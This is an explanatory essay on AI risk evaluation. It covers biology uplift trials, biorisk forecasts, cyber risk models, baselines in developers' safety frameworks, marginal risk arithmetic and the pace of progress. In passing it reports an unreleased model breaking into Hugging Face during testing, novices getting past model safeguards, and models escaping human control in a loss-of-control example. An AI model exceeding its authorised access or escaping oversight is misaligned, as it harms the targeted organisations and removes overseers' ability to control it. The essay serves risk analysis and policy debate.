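*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of hands-on work, which took place in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube. One group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Active Site blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI summaries in search results.

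Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory and had to choose their own methods and materials. The five tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a harmless virus. Together, they resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

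| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

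So few people finished the core tasks that the first row is weak evidence about AI's effect. It is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completion.

The pooled estimate in the last row draws on all five tasks and is more informative. It gives an 86% probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind, and suggests that an improvement of more than 2.6 times is unlikely. Hong and colleagues did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. There were other signs of a modest benefit: people with AI succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

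In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. They forecast that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks using the internet without AI, and 27% with AI. They overestimated both how well novices would do with the internet and how much AI would add.

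The trial can show how much 2025 models helped untrained people with separate laboratory tasks in eight weeks. It can't show whether someone could set up a secret laboratory, because Active Site supplied the equipment and materials. It also didn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists with laboratory work, or how much newer models would help anyone.

### Why does a high test score not lead to success at the bench?

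Models do better on tests than novices do with their help, partly because test questions are usually well posed. A specialist writes each question in technical terms and includes the relevant facts, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Some of this gap appears even in written trials. Zhang and colleagues found that the best model scored 49% alone on one molecular biology test, while novices with access to AI scored 25%. Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, compared with the experts' reference score of 31%, but nine of the ten novices who used Beam to plan the virus reconstruction scored zero.

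Laboratory work also depends on skills that text conveys poorly, such as keeping cells free of contamination and recognising healthy ones. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. About 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph to a model. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so consulting AI too little was probably not the only problem.

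The models made mistakes too, and novices often couldn't catch them. In the DNA task, models frequently suggested the wrong sequences or materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the control group did, but their requests were no more likely to be right. A wrong answer matters more in a laboratory than on a written test, because it can waste a week and stop every later step.

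Some of these obstacles may shrink, because models with better vision could watch an experiment and people are getting more practice with AI. For this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case. AI may still help with lab work, but a model's expert-level test score doesn't mean that a novice using it will have an expert's practical skills.

The effect may also differ by type of attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that organised groups can use information better than lone individuals because they can pool skills and equipment. Even a small improvement could matter a great deal to a state that already has specialists and advanced laboratories. The review also cautions against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratories. The ratio of 4.16 from a written test, for example, estimates something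 different from the ratio of 1.42 from a laboratory.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Anyone who uses performance in a trial to estimate the probability of a catastrophe must also estimate everything the trial left out. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to do this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The survey asked for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, first given the situation at the time and then under stated conditions.

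The median expert estimated the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. It fell to 0.4% if governments also required DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders and developers put strong safeguards on their models. By these estimates, the two measures would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points of risk that AI would add. That depends on the measures working, however, and Zhang and colleagues found that novices easily got past the safeguards on 2025 models.

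Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but o3 had already reached it when the institute had the model tested in April 2025. Taken literally, the 1.5% figure applied within months of the survey. But the experts had to guess how much an AI with a high test score would help a real attacker, and the laboratory trial suggests that people tend to overestimate this, since forecasters expected AI to more than double the completion rate and no such increase appeared. That is a reason to treat the fivefold rise with caution, though the trial tested only novices and was too small to rule out a large effect.

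### How do quantitative risk models work?

Another approach is to split the risk into parts and ask experts about each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) sets out a six-step method for this, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

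1. Choose scenarios that combine a type of attacker, target and method. The cyber study has nine.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate each factor for a world with little or no AI use, from past cases and reports on criminal activity. This is the baseline.
4. Choose a measurable sign of AI ability. The cyber study uses scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
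5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could do tasks of a given difficulty. Experts give a range as well as a best guess.
6. Have a computer pick a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiply the values, and repeat this many times. The results form a distribution of possible yearly damage.

The following figures are invented and show how modest changes combine.

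| Factor | Baseline without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts by each group a year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% |
| Damage from each success | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Expected damage a year | $100 million | $198 million |

The sixth step needs a simulation because experts are unsure about every factor. If each of the four factors could be anywhere from half to twice the best guess, their product could be anywhere from a sixteenth to sixteen times the central estimate. The extremes occur only if all four guesses are wrong in the same direction, and repeated random draws show how rarely that happens.

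In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated higher expected damage with the AI of the time than in the no-AI baseline. The estimates rose further for AI that could reliably do every task in the two tests. AI did not consistently help amateurs more than skilled attackers, or the reverse. All four factors contributed to the increase, so a trial that measures only the chance of success would miss part of it.

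The figures are only as reliable as the guesses used to produce them. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, and they disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used AI models to play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the answers. The AI models generally predicted less uplift than the humans did. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. For now, the method is mainly useful for helping people who disagree about the total find out which factor they disagree about.

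Even the size of the baseline is uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported losses of only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. If AI raised the damage by 10%, it would add $50 billion a year by the first figure and less than $2 billion by the second. Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biological weapons and found the evidence too thin to give any number.

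### Cyber capability and actual exploitation in 2026

AI's cyber abilities have since advanced rapidly. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network was hardened, and the institute had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

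This test compared models with an earlier model, not with a group of people, so it measured capability rather than uplift as the biology trials used the term. Still, if a model can carry out the whole attack, the user's skill matters much less. The test also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test therefore can't show how often a company's security staff would notice an intruder and shut it out.

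Records of real attacks have the opposite strengths and weaknesses to tests. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

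Although the share of flaws that were exploited held steady, the number at least doubled. In 2026, 1.4% of 100,000 recorded flaws is 1,400. The 2025 total was less than half as large, so the same share would have been fewer than 700. The 2026 figure could still rise, because weeks of the year remain and newly recorded flaws have had less time to attract attackers.

That doesn't mean the damage has doubled or that AI caused the whole increase. An exploited flaw may affect a handful of companies or thousands. Some of the flaws might have been exploited even without AI, but gone unrecorded in earlier years, when fewer people were looking. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, so some of those in the 2026 records were fixed before any attacker could use them. To separate these effects, analysts would need to know how many attacks would have succeeded in 2026 without AI, and nobody can observe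 that baseline.

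## Should a new model be compared with a world without AI or with the models already available?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide which other AI models to include in the baseline for judging its risks. A fixed baseline includes only the models that existed on a chosen date, or none. A moving baseline includes every model available on the day of release. The developer may need stronger safeguards under one baseline than under the other, even with the same test results.

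Comparisons with existing technology became more common in AI policy through the debate about open models. In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed that analysts ask what an open model adds to existing technology. The obvious comparisons then were search engines and Wikipedia, but existing technology now includes capable open models. In 2026, Reflection AI tested Beam against one of them, Kimi K3, and included no group with only internet access. The baseline for the same question was therefore much higher in 2026 than in 2024.

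### The case for a fixed baseline

A fixed baseline makes results from different years comparable. In its trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon, Anthropic set a threshold of 2.8 times the score of people who had only the internet, and Claude Opus 4 came close to it. If Anthropic had used the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 as the baseline, the same plans would have given a ratio of only 1.5.

A frozen baseline goes out of date. Other developers release models, which remain available even if a new one is withheld. Defences also improve, which can make a model look safer than it is when judged against the old baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe was 0.20% in 2023, and better screening of DNA orders has since cut the risk without AI to 0.10%. A model that raises it to 0.18% would seem to reduce the risk when compared with 2023, even though it makes a catastrophe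 80% more likely than it would be without AI.

A world without AI is also getting harder to reproduce in an experiment. Researchers can block AI tools for a control group, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial, but they can't undo what participants have already learned from chatbots.

### The case for a moving baseline

A moving baseline isolates the effect of the decision a developer is making. If attackers can already download an equally helpful model, withholding another one may protect very few people. Safeguards also take time and money to build, and a filter on biology questions will sometimes stop a legitimate researcher. Williams and colleagues at GovAI describe the companies' reasoning this way: they see little reason to spend resources on measures that don't make the world appreciably safer.

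They also suspect a commercial motive that the companies' policies don't mention, since strict safeguards can put a company at a disadvantage against laxer rivals. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, but a company that uses a moving baseline still has a financial interest in finding that its rivals are dangerous.

### How small steps add up

The main objection to a moving baseline is risk creep, in which total risk grows through many steps that each look small. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that its own members' use of marginal risk could cause it. If ten successive releases each raise the risk of some catastrophe by 5%, the risk ends up about 63% higher than it started (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

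| Release | Total risk (start = 100) | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110.25 | 5% | 10.25% |
| 5 | 127.6 | 5% | 27.6% |
| 10 | 162.9 | 5% | 62.9% |

Suppose a rule forbids any release that raises risk by more than 10%, and each new model raises risk by 5% over the models already available. Measured against that moving baseline, every release is allowed, even the hundredth. The second release would break the rule if the baseline were fixed at a world without AI, because two 5% increases compound to 10.25%.

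A developer can also satisfy a moving limit by taking smaller steps. A single release that raised risk by 21% would fail the 10% test, but two releases that each raised it by 10% would pass and produce the same total increase (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21). Risk can rise faster when there are several developers. If ten companies each add only 1% a month, total risk grows by about 10% a month and more than triples within a year. A limit on how much risk may rise per year across all developers would address both problems, but somebody would have to measure the total and divide the allowance among them.

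The same arithmetic shows why a fixed limit frustrates the developers who obey it. If ten companies each planned one of the ten releases, and only the last obeyed the limit by withholding its model, total risk would end up 55% above the starting level instead of 63%. That company would have given up its whole product to remove about 8 percentage points. If all ten had obeyed the limit, risk would have risen by only 5%.

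It is hard to say how much creep has happened in practice. Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous model, but Moonshot compared its hacking skills with those of models that anyone could already download. This fits the pattern in the arithmetic, but Moonshot's test scores measure only capability. Total risk also depends on how many flaws defenders have fixed in the meantime, so it may have risen much less than the scores.

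### What Anthropic's policy allows

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's framework has changed the most since then. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

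Anthropic uses different baselines for different purposes. Its threshold for new chemical or biological weapons refers to the best AI models of 2023, but when it decides whether to go ahead with a model, it may also consider what rivals are doing. It calls this marginal risk analysis, which it defines as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company acting alone can't avoid the risks its rivals pose, but a government could, and so could companies that reach an agreement.

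The policy has several protections against using a small marginal risk to hide a large total. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report, in which it has to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to what other developers' models already pose. If it concludes that the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also:

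- compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors
- explain how the comparison affected its decision
- describe the benefits of continuing
- report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve these reports. When marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must also approve the report. This is a real check, but it depends on someone deciding that the role was "major". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls in interpreting the policy, and so may decide when the rule applies even though it limits the officer's own authority.

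Anthropic has made some promises, which depend on its competitors, about models that could automate AI research or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. These promises don't cover the case in which several companies are equally advanced and only some of them are careful, which is at least as likely as the other two. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

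Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the policy started from demanding safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors were lax. Since February 2026, Anthropic has started from less demanding safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also dropped its commitment to pause when it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but it didn't weaken the safeguards it already had.

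The old commitment was always conditional. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and the company broadened this exception in October 2024. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but that readers could easily think it had bound itself. Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic more strongly on this point because it never corrected that impression.

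### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025, has two capability thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open a new route without precedent. If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but it has to confirm rigorously that this has happened and then meet these conditions:

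- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The requirement to remain more protective than the rival should prevent a race to the bottom between two companies that both run their models on their own servers. It offers much less protection when the rival's model is open-weight, because people who download the model may be able to remove its safeguards, and almost anything OpenAI did would be more protective than that. The outcome then depends almost entirely on what OpenAI counts as a "meaningful" increase, a term that Williams and colleagues say a company would first have to define.

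OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy. It considers the baseline risk from similar models that other companies have already released, even when OpenAI isn't considering lowering its safeguards.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet Californian and European rules. It uses a fixed baseline, unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, to decide whether a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. That baseline predates ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic's 2023 reference includes GPT-4. The two-year difference may matter little for biology, since OpenAI's trial found no statistically significant benefit from GPT-4, but it could matter more for writing software.

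OpenAI uses no baseline for its highest level of cyber capability. A model qualifies if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A competitor's release can't change whether a model meets that description. But the description alone doesn't show how much extra harm the model would cause.

These rules are about to change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had decided the *Preparedness Framework* no longer fitted its newest systems. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2025 rules still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. At the end of that month, OpenAI wrote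 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices.

### Other developers and the European Union

Williams and colleagues quote four more companies' frameworks. The dates in the table are important, because developers revise these documents often.

| Developer | Framework | How other models or tools enter |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security for a model whose capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security |
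| Meta | February 2025 | A model counts as critical only if a threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to current tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers help beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Meta's wording goes furthest because, read literally, it counts a model as critical only if an attack couldn't happen without it. If two companies' models could each help someone carry out the same attack, neither would be critical. A model could also stop being critical as soon as a competitor released an equivalent. Williams and colleagues note that it's unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

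Google DeepMind argues that some protections do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. Its February 2025 framework made its adoption of the protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September and has since published a newer version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that Google had raised its security level for three types of capability and added tiers below its most serious thresholds, which suggests that a company may be strengthening its safeguards even while it reserves the right to relax them.

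A code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Williams and colleagues read Commitment 6 of the code as allowing developers to consider open models when deciding how well to secure their own. They find it less clear whether developers may use the same comparison for safety measures, which Commitment 5 covers.

It is sensible to treat security and safety measures differently. Security measures stop people stealing a model, and a thief gains little by stealing one no better than a model that can be downloaded for free. Safety measures also protect the model's legitimate users, who are no safer because another unsafe model exists.

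### When does matching a laxer rival leave total risk unchanged?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both justified comparing their models with competitors' models by arguing that lowering their own safeguards might add little to total risk. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues pointed out that a company using this argument would have to judge correctly that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk.

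Companies struggle to assess the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it hadn't established whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards. For a competitor's model, it might have to rely on published claims that exaggerate the model's performance. Open-weight models are easier to assess because anyone can test them, as British and American government evaluators did with Kimi K3.

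Judging a rival's safeguards is harder. Companies keep some protections secret, and an outsider who only observes a model's answers may miss others. Commercial pressure also encourages a company to overestimate a rival's capability and underestimate its safeguards, and with either mistake the company will conclude that it can relax its own precautions.

Even perfect information wouldn't settle whether total risk stays the same. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions.

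**Awareness.** Attackers must know that the laxer model exists and can help them. Some may try only the best-known models.

Attackers must be able to switch models easily, but moving from a chatbot on a website to an open model may require expensive hardware and technical skill.

Using both models together must give attackers no extra help, but in practice one may be better at planning and the other at writing code.

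In an invented example where the first two fail, 100 people would misuse an unprotected model, but only 60 of them know about the lax rival and can use it. If the careful company keeps its safeguards, those 60 people get help. If it drops them, all 100 get help, an increase of two-thirds, even though the two models are equally capable.

The third condition matters most when an attack has several steps. If the rival's model can handle every step but one, and the careful company's model can handle that one, its safeguards protect against the whole attack. Comparing the models' average scores wouldn't reveal this.

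A defender of the practice can reply that the conditions are stricter than necessary. OpenAI allows itself to relax only if risk doesn't *meaningfully* rise, and a few attackers who fail to find the laxer model might not make a meaningful difference. A skilled group that has planned an attack for months will probably know which models are available. The objection is stronger for novices, who are also the most likely to depend on a model's help.

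For accidents, the reasoning fails much more clearly, because harm grows with the number of people exposed. Williams and colleagues mention bad medical advice, help with suicide attempts and damage to users' mental health. Suppose a model without safeguards seriously harms one user in a million each year. A rival's model with 100 million users then harms 100 people a year. If a company with 300 million users removes the same safeguards, its model harms another 300, and the total quadruples. Those 300 people would not otherwise have been using the rival's model, whereas an attacker can switch from one model to another.

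Loss of control works in a similar way. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, so the second model almost doubles the risk. Escaped models might also exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour, which would make the total harm greater than the sum of what each would do alone.

As an analogy, suppose two virus laboratories each have security so poor that they have a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The chance of a pandemic within a year is about 11% with one laboratory and 21% with both. The second laboratory therefore adds about 10 percentage points of risk, and it would be wrong to excuse that risk or assume it is small because the first laboratory already imposes a similar one.

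Williams and colleagues distinguish two ways standards could erode. A single company might drop its safeguards and prompt the rest to follow quickly, so that the least responsible developer sets the baseline for everyone. Or many companies might each make a small, defensible reduction while nobody tracks the total. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport rules do compare new systems with existing ones, but they use the existing systems as a minimum standard that new ones must meet.

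### Several developers, one catastrophe

The marginal approach has a deeper problem when several developers could each cause the same disaster. Critics who reject the approach entirely argue that there are only about three to ten leading developers, so one developer's share of the risk should be at least a tenth of the total. If the total is a substantial chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is still unacceptable.

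The estimate is roughly right when risks are small but inaccurate when they are large. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 2.97%, and removing one developer cuts it to 1.99%, a reduction of about a third.

Suppose each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone, and each is equally likely to be first. The first to build such a system has a 10% chance of having made it safe, and a safe system prevents any later disaster. These assumptions are deliberately extreme, to show how the calculation works.

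The chance that at least one developer builds the system is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. In 90% of those cases the system is unsafe, so the chance of doom is 0.992 × 0.9 = 89.28%. The same calculation for fewer developers gives the other rows.

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of doom | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
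| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer raises the chance of doom from 86.4% to 89.28%. Its marginal risk is 2.88 points, less than a thirtieth of the total and far below the third implied by the simple estimate. This corrects the critics' arithmetic but strengthens their complaint. All three developers are identical, so each can treat the other two as given and truthfully report a marginal risk of 2.88 points. The three reports add up to 8.64 points and leave out the remaining 80.64 points of risk.

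Shared technology can further widen the gap between each developer's marginal risk and the total risk. If all the developers use the same method and it turns out to be unsafe, they will tend to fail together. In the extreme case, each developer's marginal risk is zero because the others would have caused the catastrophe anyway, but the catastrophe is as likely as if one of them had been working alone.

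Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who became ill after being exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that had recognised a danger, introduced safeguards and later weakened them would find it especially hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

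### Anthropic's collective-action argument

None of this shows that a careful developer should stop while others continue. Anthropic argues that if it paused to build safeguards and its competitors didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could become more dangerous even though one company had been more cautious.

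That is a stronger claim than saying that Anthropic adds little risk. It implies that a careful developer's marginal risk could be negative, and the three-developer model can show when this would be true. If one developer has a 40% chance of making its system safe instead of 10%, and everything else stays the same, the average chance of safety with all three working is 20%, and the chance of doom is 0.992 × 0.8 = 79.4%. If the careful developer withdraws, the chance of doom returns to 86.4%, which is 7 points higher.

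A developer that is only slightly safer than its competitors can still increase the risk. With a 15% chance of making its system safe, the careful developer raises the chance of doom from 86.4% to 87.6%, because it also makes it more likely that somebody builds the system. It would need a chance of about 19%, nearly twice its rivals', just to leave the risk unchanged. If an extra competitor makes the others hurry, which the model leaves out, the careful developer has to be even safer to justify taking part. Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one, though at most a few can be right.

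Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real. They think Anthropic had to either keep its commitment to pause and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Their initial reaction to the change was "rather negative", but they came to prefer dropping the commitment openly.

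They still see drawbacks. A pause would have been a credible warning that a company thought the danger was serious, and a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model won't have the same effect. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the added reporting. Anthropic also still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It has to get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and contains significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

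Williams and Freund's most telling criticism starts from Anthropic's own argument. If no company can act safely alone, the remedy is a rule that applies to all of them, and they think Anthropic's efforts to obtain one fall short of what that argument requires. OpenAI has since taken a similar position on shared rules. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed a starting point for common safety standards.

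In the model, if such a rule made all three developers wait until each had a 40% chance of making its system safe, the chance of doom would fall to 59.5%. That is still appalling, but it is about 20 points lower than when only one developer is careful, and no developer could achieve that reduction by comparing itself with the other two.

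## Is the pace of AI progress itself a safety problem?

A model's level of capability is what it can do at a given time, and the rate of progress is how fast that level rises. Tests of hacking or biology measure the level. The rate affects how dangerous a given level is only because people need time to respond. Companies have to fix flaws in their software, researchers have to learn how to control new models, and legislators have to write rules. They have far less time to do this if AI reaches a dangerous level in one year rather than ten.

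The pace of AI progress can raise the risk from hazards, but speed harms nobody by itself, so it isn't a hazard in the way that a virus or an AI model is.

### How undefended dangers build up

Suppose each dangerous capability takes 12 months to defend against, and a new one arrives every 6 months. If people start on each defence as soon as the danger appears, two capabilities are undefended at any time. If a new one arrives every 3 months, four are. Queueing theorists call the general rule Little's law:

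number undefended = arrivals per month × months needed to defend

AI can also help the defenders. If it cuts the time needed to defend against a new capability from 12 months to 6, the number of capabilities without a defence returns to two, even with a new capability every 3 months. Faster progress therefore doesn't increase the backlog if defences speed up by the same factor.

The size of the backlog determines the risk in a typical year, but not the total risk over the period. Suppose 12 dangerous capabilities arrive, and each carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe for every year it is undefended. The table shows the total time the capabilities spend undefended.

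| New capability every | Time to defend | Defences under way at once | Undefended at once | Total time undefended | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | No limit | 2 | 12 years | 1.2% |
| 3 months | 12 months | No limit | 4 | 12 years | 1.2% |
| 3 months | 6 months | No limit | 2 | 6 years | 0.6% |
| 3 months | 12 months | Two | Up to 8 | 27 years | 2.7% |

If nothing limits the defenders, doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk but roughly halves the length of the dangerous period, so the total risk stays about the same. Someone who favours fast progress could fairly cite this result.

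If defenders can work on only two dangers at once, faster progress can raise the total risk. They keep up when a new capability arrives every 6 months, but not when one arrives every 3. At the faster pace, work on the later capabilities has to wait, the last two each stay undefended for three and a half years, and the total risk more than doubles.

Dangers can also combine, as a model that helps someone make a virus is more dangerous when another model can disable hospital computers. A faster pace leaves more capabilities undefended at the same time. Two undefended capabilities form one pair, but four form six, so attackers have many more combinations to try.

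Slower progress helps less against a danger that has no defence, such as the easily made nuclear bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment, because it only postpones the danger.

Software flaws offer a partial test of the model, because organisations publish counts of them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers and that were still waiting for a fix, or about 22 for each one fixed.

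The ledger is a snapshot, so it can't show how long fixes take. Many of the reports may be recent, and the flaws aren't equally serious. A flaw known only to its finder and the maintainer is also less dangerous than one criminals have discovered. Still, the backlog is what the model would predict if AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can deal with them.

Anthropic moved staff to security work this autumn and found and fixed a larger number of security issues in its own systems, more than 18,000, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). These may have been easier to fix than the flaws in the ledger. Anthropic also controlled the systems and could reassign staff, whereas many maintainers of free software are volunteers.

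### What people need the time for

Safety research is the use of extra time that AI developers mention most. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to learn how to make models follow human intentions. He considers today's models a rich source of evidence about what can go wrong, but that evidence loses value if a different kind of model replaces them before researchers finish studying them.

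Testing also has trouble keeping up with AI progress. Active Site's laboratory trial took eight weeks, and the models it used were out of date by the time the results appeared in 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Developers can run quicker tests without human participants, but those omit the practical obstacles that mattered most in the laboratory.

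Some defences against AI hazards depend on people outside AI companies, whose work takes time. A hospital has to install a software update without interrupting care, and a vaccine has to go through trials. Public decisions can take even longer. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and the law came into force only in August 2024.

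AI can speed up some of this work more than the rest. It can search for flaws or run experiments on other models, but it can't make a patient's immune system respond to a vaccine sooner or shorten the time an electorate needs to discuss a question before voting. As AI speeds up everything else, these slow steps account for more of the total delay. It is therefore optimistic to assume that AI would halve the time needed to defend against every danger.

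### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic treats a sharp acceleration as a danger sign in its own right. In its policy, Anthropic reasons that if AI speeds up AI research enough, all the other threats it watches for could develop very quickly. It will consider this threshold crossed in either of two situations:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
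- AI progress is running at twice its earlier rate, or Anthropic expects it to, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

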